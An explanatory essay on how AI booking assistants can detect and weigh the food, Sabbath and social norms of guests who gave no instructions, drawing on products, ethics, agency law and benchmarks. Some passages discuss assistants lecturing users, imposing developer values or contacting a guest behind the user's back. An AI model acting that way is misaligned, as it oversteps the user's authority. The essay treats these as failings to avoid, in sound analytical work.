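# How personal AI assistants can infer and respect the dietary, religious and social norms of the people a task affects

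## Requests that affect people who gave no instructions

A personal AI assistant is software that follows instructions in ordinary language to do tasks such as booking tables, ordering food, filling in calendars and planning trips. One person gives the instructions, but the results often affect other people. Some of them follow rules about food, drink, holy days or whom they spend time with that the first person forgot to mention or never knew. To find out about these rules, or decide what to do when it can't, an assistant must draw inferences from limited evidence and consider manners, religious practice and privacy.

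In an invented example, a user writes to an assistant, "Book dinner for my team on Friday at 8, somewhere nice." Seven guests will come. Guest A ordered a meatless dish at both earlier team lunches. Guest B's shared calendar is blocked every Friday from sunset. Guest C said in an old email that she is vegan. The assistant has no evidence about the other four, who may also have dietary restrictions.

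The user here is the person who instructs the assistant. An affected person is anyone else who must live with the result of a task, so all seven guests count. An unstated requirement is a condition that the result must meet but that is not stated in the request. The invented request specifies a day, an hour and, loosely, a standard of restaurant. If Guest C still avoids animal products, the request also has at least one unstated requirement, which the user may not know about.

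### What an agentic assistant does and what it can read

An agentic assistant answers in text, as a chatbot does, but also carries out tasks for its user, through other companies' services or by navigating websites. Amazon's Alexa+ is one such assistant. In its launch announcement, updated in July 2026, Amazon (2025) gives the example of a broken oven. Alexa+ finds a repairer through the Thumbtack website, logs in, arranges the visit and reports back, and the user doesn't need to supervise.

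Users have more say in restaurant bookings. According to Amazon's help page *About Dining Reservations with Alexa+*, the assistant may first ask about the type of food, the time and the location. It then offers a few recommendations and asks permission before sharing certain profile details with the reservation service. A user who knows the guests well could catch a bad choice at that point, but the guests have no chance to do so.

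What the assistant can know about them depends on what it can read. There are four main places to look.

Email is the richest source of information about people who gave the assistant no instructions. Alexa+ users can forward emails and share messages, documents and photos for the assistant to store or act on. Google goes further with Personal Intelligence, a feature it launched in the United States in January 2026 for its assistant Gemini. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026) describes the feature as optional, and users who turn it on choose which Google apps to link, including Gmail and Google Photos. In the invented example, Guest C's old email would be in this kind of archive.

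Calendars show when people are busy and often hide why. Guest B's block is typical in that respect.

An assistant's memory is a store of facts that it keeps from one conversation to the next. Users volunteer some of these facts, and the assistant asks for others. Amazon's *Conversations with Alexa+* explains that Alexa asks users questions to get to know them, and mentions recipe searches that take account of their dietary preferences.

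Past orders are the last source. Shopifreaks' *Alexa+ Can Now Order Food Delivery From Grubhub and Uber Eats* (2026) reported that Amazon made past orders sync automatically when it added delivery from those two services. Guest A's two meatless lunches would appear in the user's order history only if the user had placed the team's orders.

All four sources belong to the user, which shapes what an assistant looks for in them. Google says that when a user asks for restaurants near a hotel, Gemini searches recent emails for the trip, then looks up past restaurant reservations "to understand what you love", where "you" is the user. A similar search for the invented team dinner could give a very good picture of the user's taste in restaurants and still miss the one email that matters to Guest C. Google's *Bringing the power of Personal Intelligence to more people* offers help with a family getaway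 "without having to give all the context". That promise seems fair for the user's own habits, but the user's records may not contain the context for the rest of the family.

### Vegan, kosher and halal eating

Three diets come up repeatedly in group meals, and people often confuse them with one another or with vegetarianism. Hidden ingredients and certification complicate all three, but the core rules are short.

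Vegans eat nothing that comes from an animal, which rules out meat, fish, dairy, eggs and, for most vegans, honey. Vegetarians avoid meat and fish but usually eat dairy and eggs. A mushroom risotto finished with parmesan is therefore unsuitable for vegans, and also for some vegetarians, because traditional parmesan is made with calf rennet. Many vegans avoid animal products out of concern for animals, others for their health or the climate, and they differ in strictness. Some refuse to eat in a restaurant that serves meat, while others will eat a little butter when they travel.

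Kosher food meets the dietary laws of Judaism. The laws allow land animals that chew the cud and have split hooves, such as cattle and sheep but not pigs. They allow fish with fins and scales, but not shellfish. Permitted animals and birds must be slaughtered by a prescribed method. The laws also forbid eating blood or combining meat with milk, so observant Jews keep separate pots and plates for meat and dairy. A plain vegetable dish from an ordinary restaurant can therefore be unacceptable to one Jewish guest and fine for another. Some eat only in restaurants under rabbinic supervision, some order fish or vegetables anywhere, some avoid only pork and shellfish, and many Jews keep none of these rules.

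Halal is Arabic for "permitted" and, when applied to food, means what Islamic law allows. The law forbids pork, blood, animals that died without slaughter, and intoxicants, including wine in a sauce. It requires that permitted animals be slaughtered by a cut to the throat, with the name of God spoken over them. Muslims disagree about whether a slaughterhouse may stun the animal first, whether meat from Christian or Jewish slaughterers is acceptable, and which seafood is halal. In practice, some Muslims look for a halal restaurant, some order fish elsewhere, and some drink wine.

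### Rules about time, alcohol, venue and seating

Even if the menu suits a guest, the date or time of a dinner may prevent them from attending. The Jewish Sabbath runs from sunset on Friday until nightfall on Saturday, and Jews who observe it strictly do not drive, handle money or use a phone during those hours. If that is what Guest B's calendar block means in the invented example, choosing a kosher restaurant would not help, because the dinner is on a Friday. In London the sun sets before four in December and after nine in June, so a dinner at 8 would begin well into the Sabbath in December, while in June it would begin before the Sabbath and run into it.

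Other traditions also have dietary rules that depend on the time or day. Muslims who fast during Ramadan do not eat or drink from dawn to sunset. Many observant Jains do not eat after dark. Catholics who keep the traditional discipline give up meat on Fridays in Lent but may eat fish, so a fish menu on those days could suit them but not a vegan.

What other people drink can matter to a guest as much as what the guest drinks. Some Muslims will not sit at a table where others are drinking, and a guest in recovery from alcoholism may want to stay out of a wine bar without having any religious objection. Ordering a soft drink doesn't help in either case, because the venue itself is unsuitable. Seating can matter too. In some strictly observant Jewish and Muslim communities, unrelated men and women do not sit together at social events. An assistant that searches only for restaurants with suitable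 dishes will miss all of these requirements.

### Hard constraints and soft preferences

A hard constraint is a condition that no benefit elsewhere can outweigh. Religious prohibitions are the standard example, and severe allergies work the same way. Religious law does allow exceptions, above all to save a life, but they don't apply to booking a restaurant. A soft preference, such as a quiet room, Thai food or a short walk from the office, can be traded against other preferences.

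The difference matters because the obvious way to choose for a group is to average everyone's scores. Suppose, in the invented example, that one restaurant would score 9 out of 10 with six of the guests and 0 with Guest C, because it serves nothing vegan. Its average would be about 7.7. A second restaurant would score 7 with everybody. The first restaurant has the higher average, but Guest C would have nothing to eat there. An assistant that treats Guest C's diet as a hard constraint rules out the first restaurant before it compares scores.

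The words people use don't reliably separate hard constraints from soft preferences. Amazon's launch announcement describes a family in which the user loves pizza, the daughter is vegetarian and the partner is gluten-free. Loving pizza is a soft preference. The daughter's vegetarianism is probably a hard constraint, though some vegetarians make exceptions. "Gluten-free" could mean that the partner has coeliac disease, in which small amounts of gluten damage the gut, or feels better without bread. An assistant that records all three as "dietary preferences", Amazon's own term, loses the distinction that matters most when a restaurant can satisfy only two of them.

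Two guests may both avoid pork, one because his religion forbids it and the other because he dislikes the taste, so the assistant should assign the label to each person rather than to the diet.

### Two kinds of error

An assistant can miss a real requirement or assume one that doesn't exist, and the two errors harm different people.

When the assistant misses a requirement, most of the harm falls on the affected person. In the invented dinner, Guest C gets a side salad, unknowingly eats vegetables cooked in butter, or has to raise the problem with the waiter in front of her colleagues. Guest B, if the Sabbath explanation is right, stays away and perhaps makes up an excuse. The user may be embarrassed, have to book again, and possibly owe a fee, since Amazon's help page warns that the reservation service's terms may include cancellation charges. But Guest C, unlike the user, had no say in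 the request. If she keeps quiet out of politeness, neither the user nor the assistant learns of the mistake, and the same restaurant looks like a good choice next time.

Wrongly assuming a requirement usually does less harm than missing a real one, but it affects more people. Suppose the assistant books a vegetarian restaurant because it infers that Guest A is a vegetarian, when Guest A only ordered risotto twice because it looked good. Seven people then have a narrower menu, which is a minor inconvenience for most of them.

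This error becomes more serious in two situations. The first is when other people can see the assumption. A booking note that asks for a kosher meal for Guest B attributes a religion to Guest B in front of the restaurant and perhaps the whole team. A wrong guess is embarrassing and may look like stereotyping, while a correct one may disclose something that Guest B had kept private at work, which is one reason why assistants need separate rules for handling stored facts. The second is when acting on the assumption excludes another guest. If the assistant moves the dinner to Thursday for a Sabbath that Guest B does not keep, it may pick the one evening when another guest has no childcare.

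Assuming the strictest rule when in doubt is a weaker policy than it sounds. Choosing a restaurant with a decent vegan main course on an otherwise ordinary menu works well because nobody gives up much, but the policy works badly when the precaution involves moving the event to another day or openly attributing a belief to someone.

### What assistants on the market do in late 2026

Companies already sell assistants that handle parts of this. By the end of October 2026 Alexa+ had reached thirteen countries, most of them through early-access programmes. Amazon (2026) describes an assistant that recognises family members and learns their tastes and habits. Amazon's example from the Italian launch in April 2026 is the closest to the invented dinner. A user tells Alexa+ to remember that Laura is vegetarian and later asks for a restaurant for dinner with Laura, and the assistant connects the two.

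This prevents a common failure, in which the user knows about a guest's diet but forgets it when booking. It works because the user supplied the fact and then named the guest. But "my team" doesn't identify anyone. Guest C mentioned her diet to the user in an email, perhaps years ago, and nobody told the assistant to store it. Amazon's example also comes from a product announcement, which shows what the company intends but doesn't include a success rate.

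Laguilles (2026) reports in *Zest launches AI restaurant concierge for group chats* that users can add a concierge from Zest Maps, a restaurant-discovery company in San Francisco, to a group text conversation. The concierge weighs the participants' tastes, suggests places for the whole group and books through OpenTable and Resy. Participants can object to a bad suggestion before the booking goes through, which Guest C cannot do when her colleague talks to an assistant alone.

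The concierge relies heavily on dining history. It can draw on up to two years of an existing user's activity, along with stated preferences. Users can share more by linking a payment card, which logs restaurant visits automatically, according to the Zest Maps App Store listing. The company's chief executive, Mario Gomez-Hall, told Laguilles, "We focus on where you've actually been," in contrast to assistants that begin by asking people what they like. In a release from before the concierge, Zest Maps (2026) says it looks for patterns in that history such as cuisine, ambience, timing, vibe and price.

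Such a record suits soft preferences much better than hard constraints. A card payment normally shows the restaurant and the amount but not the dish. A vegan whose colleagues keep choosing steakhouses would build up a history of steakhouses. Laguilles does not mention dietary restrictions, so they would presumably have to come from stated preferences or from someone mentioning them in the chat.

Yelp, the review site, relaunched its assistant in April 2026 to cover every category of business on the site. Yelp (2026) says the assistant can reserve tables at thousands of restaurants that use the company's booking software, and can handle "complex and highly specific requests" by drawing on reviews, photos and business information. A sample request in MacRumors' *Yelp's AI Assistant Can Now Book Restaurants, Doctors, and More* is for birthday dinner spots with vegan options and heated outdoor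 seating. The user has already done the hard part by knowing that somebody needs vegan food and including it in the request.

People can also start a restaurant booking from a general chatbot. Resy, a reservation service, now shows live table availability beneath the restaurants that ChatGPT suggests, and one of its sample requests is "great sushi near me for four tonight". This request gives the cuisine, place and evening, but the only information it includes about the other three diners is the size of the party.

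## Whose norms an assistant should follow

Suppose the assistant in the hypothetical dinner searches the user's email before booking and finds a message from Guest C saying she is vegan. The assistant must decide whether her diet should limit the choice of restaurant, and what to do if the user would rather it didn't. The answers depend on whom the assistant works for and what it owes everyone else.

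On one view, the assistant serves the user, and guests matter only because the user cares about them. On another, the assistant owes the guests something directly. On a third, good behaviour means balancing the interests of the user, the affected people, the developer and society. Because a program can't be fined or shamed, saying that an assistant "owes" something is shorthand for a standard that applies to the people who build and deploy it.

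Three hypothetical versions of the dinner help distinguish these views. A forgetful user has forgotten Guest C's diet and would be mortified if Guest C had to raise it at the table. An indifferent user writes, "I know she's vegan, book the steakhouse anyway." A deceptive user thinks the diet is a fad and asks the assistant to add a note to the booking asking the restaurant to cook Guest C's risotto with butter and chicken stock and tell her it's vegan.

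### Serving only the user

The argument for serving only the user starts with the user's responsibility for the result. Guest C will complain to the user, the colleague who invited her, rather than to the software. The user also knows things that an inbox may not show, such as that she gave up veganism last spring or suggested the steakhouse herself. If the assistant overrules the user because of an old email, it may be substituting its guess for what the user knows.

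An assistant that answers to one person is also easier to check. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models on scripted bookings, including table reservations. A model succeeds if it places the order the user would have placed, stays within its authority, gets consent where the user wants to give it, shares only what the service needs and reports truthfully. Success rates ran from 2% to 82%. Liu ran the models with step-by-step reasoning off or set low, so stronger settings might do better, but the job is clearly not trivial even when only the user counts. None of the conditions for success concerns the other diners, and the twelve personal details that the model must handle with care all belong to the user.

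This view is less callous than it sounds, because most people who organise a dinner want their guests to eat. But it protects Guest C only as long as the user means well.

### Owing the guests something directly

The first argument for a direct duty is that Guest C, unlike the user, didn't choose to delegate the booking. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, argue that a user's consent to delegate a task doesn't settle whether an action that affects someone else is legitimate. In their example, being able to open a shared calendar doesn't give an assistant authority to cancel another person's meeting.

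How much the assistant owes Guest C is harder to say. A minimal duty would forbid injuring or deceiving her. A stronger duty would make every guest's hard constraints binding on the booking, whatever the user wants. But if one guest won't sit with people who are drinking, this duty would let him decide whether six others can drink alcohol. Hosts don't normally owe their guests that much, since guests can decline an invitation, and it isn't clear why booking the table with software would create a new obligation.

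A middle position would give the assistant a duty to consider the guest's rule, mention it to the user, and look for an option that satisfies it without much trouble or expense. A decent human assistant would do this much without waiting for instructions.

### Balancing four parties

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) describe alignment (roughly, getting an AI system to act on the right goals and values) as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society. They reject the view that it involves only one assistant and one user. Society includes people who don't use the assistant, so Guest C counts as part of society rather than as a separate party.

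Gabriel and colleagues consider an assistant misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense. It may put its own goals or the developer's ahead of the user or society. It may also favour the user at society's expense, as when someone uses the technology to dominate others, or society at the user's expense, if it unduly limits the user's freedom for a collective goal. They also include cases in which the user or society suffers and no party gains.

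On this list, booking the forgetful user's steakhouse is one of the failures that benefit nobody, since Guest C goes hungry and the user never wanted that. An assistant so insistent on accommodating guests that the user can't book an ordinary meal is also misaligned, which is hard to explain if the assistant has a strong direct duty to guests.

The main difficulty is deciding what counts as "disproportionately". Gabriel and colleagues think that intuition will often be enough, and that otherwise the answer depends on principles that people endorse after fair public deliberation, which may vary with local custom. They discuss one candidate, John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which people may act as they wish unless they harm others. Harm here means injuring particular people or setting back important interests in which they have rights. Guest C plausibly has a right not to be tricked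 into eating butter, but probably no right to a vegan main course at a colleague's dinner. No public has deliberated on the many cases between these two, so in practice the developer picks the default.

### Where the views agree and where they part

The views agree about the forgetful user. Even an assistant that cares only about the user should avoid the steakhouse, or at least mention Guest C's email, because the user would want it to. An assistant can therefore do much of the practical work, such as noticing that something is missing and finding out what, before anyone settles the philosophical disagreement.

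These views give different answers when the user doesn't care about Guest C's diet. If only the user counts, the assistant books the steakhouse. If every hard constraint binds, it refuses. If it has a duty of consideration, it might tell the user that the menu has nothing vegan except a side salad, offer to ask the kitchen for a proper dish, and then book what the user chooses. This last approach seems right for a single dinner, where the harm is real but modest and Guest C can eat beforehand or stay at home.

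A balancing view can also account for repetition. Suppose the user holds every team dinner on a Friday night. If Guest B keeps the Sabbath, he misses all of them, including the ones where people discuss promotions. He then loses much more than one meal, and in some countries the employer may face problems under discrimination law. An assistant that looks at each booking separately would miss this. Another problem is how to combine the interests of several guests who want incompatible things, even when the user wishes them all well.

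The direct-duty and balancing views both imply that the assistant should not send the note for the deceptive user. The view that the assistant should serve only the user doesn't imply this on its own. Its defenders can say that the user would regret the trick, but some users wouldn't. Most defenders would add that the assistant must never help to harm others, but this gives Guest C a claim that doesn't depend on what the user cares about. They have then accepted the minimal direct duty.

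### What agency law requires of a human agent

Agency law dealt with a similar problem long before AI assistants existed. It covers a person, the agent, who agrees to act on behalf of another, the principal, and under the principal's control. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares its rules with how computer scientists think about AI agents.

An agent's authority covers what the principal has said and whatever else the agent reasonably understands the task to need. Riedl and Desai give the example of an agent asked to get a document delivered by 10 a.m. the next day for no more than $100. An agent who picks a $95 courier over a $75 postal service with recent delivery problems is probably acting within that authority. An agent who spends $150 may have to cover the extra $50. By the same reasoning, "Book dinner for my team" implies a place where the team can eat, so an assistant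 that avoids the steakhouse for the forgetful user is following its instructions. It would exceed its instructions if it avoided the steakhouse after the indifferent user had chosen it.

Loyalty requires the agent to act for the principal's benefit. An agent who buys goods for $9,000 can't bill the principal $10,000 and keep the difference. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that self-interest is the main cause of such problems with human agents, but that evidence of AI agents pursuing their own interests is limited, though growing. The company behind the assistant is a more obvious worry. Riedl and Desai imagine an assistant that buys an item for $450 when it is on sale elsewhere for $425, because the assistant's maker has a deal with the more expensive seller. A similar deal with a steakhouse chain would hurt both the user and Guest C.

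The law also protects some outsiders. If an agent hides that it acts for someone else, the other side can hold the agent to the contract. If an agent exceeds its authority, the other side can sue for the loss. In the invented dinner, these rules would help the restaurant. Riedl and Desai discuss bots that reserve and resell restaurant tables, sometimes leaving the restaurant with an empty table and nobody to pursue. The rules wouldn't help Guest C, who signs nothing and deals with no agent. Laws outside the agency relationship give her some protection, since a principal can't authorise an agent to break them, but they don't require the agent to look after her dinner.

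Riedl and Desai object that the standard model in computer science contains only two parties, the agent and whoever sets its objective. Researchers have worked a lot on inferring what an incomplete instruction means, but much less on loyalty or on people outside the pair. Developers commonly train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and Riedl and Desai would add loyalty to the user and openness about whom the agent represents. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) finds the same gap on loyalty and conflicts of interest. It treats the law as a list of harms to avoid, because the rules for human agents would fit software badly if applied directly.

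The complaint seems fair, but addressing it would still leave out guests, because the outsiders in Riedl and Desai's examples trade with the agent. Tests built on agency law have a similar limit. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tests negotiating agents on five duties: loyalty, obedience to authority, confidentiality, candour and diligence. Across 17 open-weight models, 48% of the agreements breached at least one duty. Those breaches harm the principal. Liu also wrote a check for false claims to the other side, which would protect an outsider, but left it out of the reported numbers.

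### What developers tell their models about other people

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (version of 27 October 2025), which sets out how its models should behave, ranks instructions by authority. Fixed "root" rules come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the instructions of developers who build on the model, the user's instructions, and guidelines that context can override. Quoted text and tool outputs have no authority by default. Guest C's email therefore counts as information, and even if she had written "never book me a table at a steakhouse", the assistant would not have to follow it as an instruction. Without this rule, anyone could take control of an assistant by emailing its user.

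An assistant can still consider her interests as part of serving the user's. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that, since October 2025, a model may sometimes give relevant tool outputs implicit authority when this fits the user's intent and avoids unintended side effects. In September 2025, OpenAI added principles under which agents should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer the least disruptive approach. The most recent update, of 18 August 2026, deals mainly with teenagers, false premises and clarity about a model's limits, and OpenAI's summary of it lists no new rule on third parties.

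People outside the conversation also have some protection that users can't remove. One of OpenAI's stated goals is to prevent serious harm to "users or others", and the root rules mostly forbid things such as direct physical harm and breaking the law. These rules would plainly apply if the deceptive user wanted to hide nuts in the food of a guest with a severe allergy. Hiding butter in a vegan's risotto or wine in a Muslim guest's sauce doesn't cause comparable physical harm, and whether it is illegal depends on the country. Breaking a religious rule can be serious for reasons that a ban on bodily harm doesn't cover.

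OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, published in March 2026, explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. Together, these rules come close to having the assistant serve only the user, with minimum protections for everyone else.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is closer to the minimal direct duty. It uses the legal term "principals" for those whose instructions Claude follows: Anthropic, businesses that build on Claude, and users. Anthropic also wants Claude to consider other people's wellbeing and, like a good professional, not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. In a negotiation, for example, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing its interests. These standards address the case of the deceptive user fairly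 directly but leave the case of the indifferent user to judgement.

### Notice and a way to object

Guest C would be better placed if she could find out about the booking in time and object to it. Public descriptions of agent systems offer little help with this. Shi and DiFranzo examined 63 documents, including 46 research papers, with the rest mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. Thirty of the documents clearly showed effects on third parties. Only one clearly described a way for a person to challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy, and it was about designing contestable AI in general, not a working agent.

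Other safeguards were nearly as rare in these documents. Six clearly described a pause before a consequential action, and two a way to repair the effects afterwards. Shi and DiFranzo used one coder and chose the sample for its detail, so the counts don't show how common these safeguards are in general. They also didn't test deployed products, which may have controls that no public document describes. Many more documents were coded "partial", including 28 that hinted at a way to object, so the problem often seems to be that developers mention human review or feedback without explaining how an outsider would use it.

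Shi and DiFranzo recommend showing affected people the action that involved them, the organisation responsible and a way to correct the action. A team dinner doesn't need a formal complaints procedure, because Guest C can message her colleague. But the invitation could include a note that the booking is provisional until Wednesday and a request to reply if the place or time doesn't work. This would take almost no effort and would help Guest B as much as Guest C.

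### The assistant as moral supervisor

A serious objection is that people use an assistant to get things done, and one that protects guests' norms starts to supervise its user's manners. It may have the facts wrong, has little information about the relationships involved, and has no mandate to judge its user's behavior. An indifferent user who gets a lecture about inclusion with every booking will stop reading the messages or switch to another product.

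Riedl and Desai give a similar example. A user wants a phonograph for under $500, and the assistant passes over the cheapest seller in favour of one committed to ending animal cruelty, because it was trained to favour that cause. They regard this as a breach of loyalty, in which the developer has imposed its own idea of harmlessness on the user. A user could make the same complaint about an assistant that books vegan restaurants because its developer disapproves of meat. If the assistant instead suggests one because Guest C is vegan, it is passing on a fact about the user's own dinner. The two bookings might look identical to the user, so the assistant should give its reason.

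Giving the reason is also the best reply to the objection. In most cases the assistant doesn't need to override anyone. It can write, "Guest C mentioned in an email that she's vegan, and this place has no vegan main course. Book it anyway?" A user who forgot will be grateful for the reminder, and one who doesn't mind can answer yes. One such message, sent just before the booking becomes hard to undo, brings Guest C's diet to the user's attention and leaves the decision to the user. The assistant shouldn't ask again at every step, because Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval produce fatigue and superficial consent. Developers also have their own rules about when a question is worth asking.

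Disclosure doesn't help when the user already knows about Guest C's diet and is relying on Guest C not to discover the deception. The assistant then has to decline the false note, but it can still book the table, which is far from supervising the user's life. The user could call the restaurant directly, so declining may not save Guest C's dinner, but it keeps the assistant out of the deception.

Warning her directly would go much further, because the assistant would be contacting someone behind the user's back, perhaps because it misread a joke. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's principle that an agent acts only within a scope agreed with the user. I doubt a warning could be justified for butter in a risotto, though the argument is stronger when a guest's life is at risk.

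## Noticing that a requirement was left unsaid

An assistant can't weigh Guest C's dietary restrictions against the user's wishes until it knows she has them. In the invented dinner, nothing in the request prompts it to check for dietary restrictions. A restaurant's booking form needs little more than a date, a time and the size of the party, so the assistant could complete the booking without learning that a requirement had been left out.

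An assistant can notice an unstated requirement by working out whom the task will affect, listing the kinds of norm the task could break, and searching the records it can read for signs that any of those norms apply to those people. It should do this before it books anything.

### From a request to a list of things to check

When a user says "my team", the assistant needs to find out who is on it. It could take names from the invitation to the last team lunch, a group email address or the user's contacts. These lists go out of date, so the assistant should compare two sources if it can. A mailing list, for example, may still include someone who left in March and omit a contractor who joined last week.

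For a dinner, the norms to consider concern food, drink, the date and hour, the venue and the seating, while a weekend away could involve travelling on a holy day or sharing a bedroom, and a gift could contain alcohol or leather. Listing these for each task helps the assistant notice rules that the request would never suggest. It also limits the search to relevant information, which for a dinner includes what the guests eat but not their salaries.

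For Guest B, the obvious check is whether he is free on Friday at 8. In London in December, the assistant will find a clash and may conclude that he has another engagement that week. In June it may find no clash, because the block in his calendar starts later than the dinner. If it looks at the whole evening, and at several other Fridays, it will find that the block recurs every week and starts at a different time each month. It won't yet know why, but it will have reason to think that moving the dinner to the following Friday won't help.

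Guest C's email is much clearer but harder to find. It is old and may have been about something else, such as a birthday cake for the office. A search for messages about Friday's dinner would miss it, so the assistant has to look for any message from Guest C that mentions what she eats. Searching for "vegan" would find this email, but another guest might have written "no dairy for me, thanks", so the search should match meanings as well as exact words. Checking seven guests for five kinds of norm takes 35 searches, which is a small job for software.

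The assistant should then write down what it found, with a source and a date for each entry. For the example dinner, it would list Guest C's email, Guest B's unexplained Friday block and Guest A's two meatless lunches. It should write "nothing found" beside the other four names, not "no requirements", because the user's email may contain no more about the diet of a Muslim colleague who has never had a reason to discuss food with the user than about that of someone who eats everything.

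### Do assistants look before they act?

In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested how well AI agents find unstated requirements. Each of their 205 scenarios, set on a simulated iPhone, starts with a simple request and has hidden rules that the agent can discover by exploring. The agent sees the request and a list of apps and actions, and is told that it must look up the current settings. It can take up to 50 steps. Another model then checks the agent's actions against a list of conditions, usually three to five, and the agent passes only if it meets them all.

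The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of the scenarios. GPT-5 passed 44.9%, a difference within the margin of error, and the weakest model passed 4.9%. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 72.7% of the conditions in a scenario. The pass rate is stricter and seems the better measure for a group booking, because meeting most of the conditions can still leave one guest with nothing to eat.

These rates don't show how often agents fail at ordinary requests, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter selected difficult ones. They kept a scenario only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed, so every scenario is solvable.

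Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 runs in which the agent met some conditions but missed others it could have discovered, and they found three patterns in these failures.

The most relevant finding is that agents didn't explore enough. In one scenario, a user wants captions during a lecture. Most agents turned on captions on the phone, although the sound was going to an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Gemini 3 Flash first checked where the phone was playing and got the answer right. Agents skipped this check in 73% of the scenarios that involved playing media on another device. In the invented dinner, the equivalent mistake is to check which restaurants have a table on Friday without ever opening Guest B's calendar.

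Agents also left jobs half done. When two people wanted to share a pair of earphones, 89% of the models in that comparison switched the phone to mono so each person would hear everything, but only 11% also evened out the volume between the two ears. An assistant makes a similar mistake if it finds Guest C's email but then picks a restaurant because its website says "vegan-friendly", without looking at the menu.

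The remaining pattern was that, in 64% of cases where the user's need was clearly temporary, agents changed a setting and made no plan to change it back. An assistant could make a similar mistake after the hypothetical dinner by saving "vegan" as the user's own preference and excluding steakhouses from every later search.

A few scenarios affect people who gave the agent no instructions. In one, a user wants to send a youth sports roster to a tournament organiser, and the files contain children's home addresses and their parents' phone numbers. Agents tended to send everything. They already had the sensitive details, so more searching wouldn't have helped. They needed to consider the children as well as the user and the organiser, which is why the first step is to list the people a task affects.

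The agents could not ask the user anything. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter chose this rule because many assistants work in the background, where interruptions are unwelcome, and they describe knowing when to ask as a separate skill. As a result, the test mostly measures how well agents search. Searching is the skill needed for Guest C, since the answer is in the user's email. Even a perfect search would fail for the four guests about whom the assistant has found nothing, so the assistant's main decision there is whether to ask.

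The 16 models don't include later ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, so 48.3% is a figure for early 2026. Newer models may well do better, but not necessarily. GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5% of the scenarios and GPT-5.2 33.7%, both well below the older GPT-5. Giving models more time to reason added at most about 1.5 percentage points.

### Knowing a norm and acting on it

An assistant that can correctly say vegans don't eat butter may still fail to consider this when booking a table. Qiu, Fabbri and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents*, measured an early version of this gap with a benchmark called CASA. In one example, a user shops for wine as a gift for someone in Iran, where alcohol is illegal. When models worked as agents on shopping sites and forums, they pointed out fewer than 10% of such problems and went along with unsuitable website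 content more than 40% of the time. The same models did better as ordinary chatbots. On forum questions, GPT-4o recognised the problem 57% of the time as a chatbot and about 8% as an agent. Those models are long out of date, so the rates are of historical interest, but a more recent test with a different unstated value found a similar gap.

Brazilek, Christoph and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight*, tested whether AI travel agents avoid activities that exploit animals when the user hasn't mentioned animals. Their benchmark, TAC (Travel Agent Compassion), has 13 scenarios. In one, a user wants an authentic cultural spectacle in Seville, and the agent's seven options include a bullfight, a tour of a farm that breeds fighting bulls, a flamenco show and a night tour of the royal palace. Each scenario has four versions, which vary the prices, the ratings and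 the order of the list. Every model went through each version three times, for a total of 156 observations per model.

An agent that chose at random would avoid animal exploitation 65% of the time, and none of the ten models did better. Claude Opus 4.8 came closest at 64.7%. The other nine did significantly worse, with GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 both at 19%.

The baseline doesn't show that nine of the models are worse than indifferent to animals, because Brazilek and colleagues wrote the harmful option to match the user's request better than any other. An agent that only tries to give users what they describe would book the bullfight every time and score close to 0%, even with no bias against animals. A random agent scores 65% only because it ignores the request. A model at 19% may be avoiding some harmful options despite their good match, and Claude Opus 4.8 may be avoiding most of them. Brazilek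 and colleagues acknowledge the problem, but they didn't measure how closely each option matched its request. They also have no figures for human travel agents, which would be a much better standard of comparison.

The comparison between two system prompts is easier to interpret. A system prompt contains the standing instructions a company gives a model before the user's request. The standard prompt in TAC describes a neutral booking service, while the other describes a travel company that cares about the people, animals and places involved in a trip, without specifying what to book. With the second prompt, all ten models avoided animal exploitation more often, by 17 to 77 percentage points and 48 on average. Claude Opus 4.8 avoided it 94% of the time. Brazilek and colleagues point out that some of the gain may come from a general ability to follow instructions. Even so, the models must have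 been able to tell which activities were harmful, since neither prompt identified them.

These results only partly apply to guests' norms. In the invented dinner, a highly rated steakhouse may likewise be the best match for "somewhere nice" but the worst choice for Guest C. A short standing instruction to consider everyone who will attend would probably help too, though TAC doesn't test this.

The main difference is that TAC contains no unstated requirement for the agent to find. No email shows that the user or a companion objects to bullfighting, and some users who ask for an authentic spectacle in Seville want to see a bullfight. An agent that steers them to flamenco may be applying a value that nobody on the trip holds, whereas Guest C's diet is a fact about someone who will be at the meal. A model could therefore do badly on TAC and still look after guests well if it searches for their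 requirements.

Assistants may be more likely to miss less familiar norms. The models avoided swims with captive dolphins in Hawaii 83% of the time, but camel rides in Morocco only 2% of the time. Across the 13 scenarios, they did better when a larger share of public discussion of the activity was about animal welfare (a rank correlation of 0.58), though 13 scenarios are too few to draw firm conclusions. If guests' norms follow the same pattern, an assistant would account for veganism fairly often but hardly ever for the Jain practice of not eating after dark. Checking a written list of norms would then help most with less discussed practices like the Jain one.

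An assistant can overlook even a stated requirement when another person wants something that conflicts with it. *CURATE* (Alberts, Lupu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 337 cases in each of five scenarios. A simulated user mentioned a severe allergy, phobia, trauma trigger or physical limitation, asked a few trivia questions, and then asked whether to go ahead with an activity that would be dangerous for them. Pass rates dropped when the user added that one partner or friend would love the activity, and they generally fell further with each additional person who would. Unrelated remarks about three other people had a much smaller effect, so the conflict lowered pass rates more than the extra length did.

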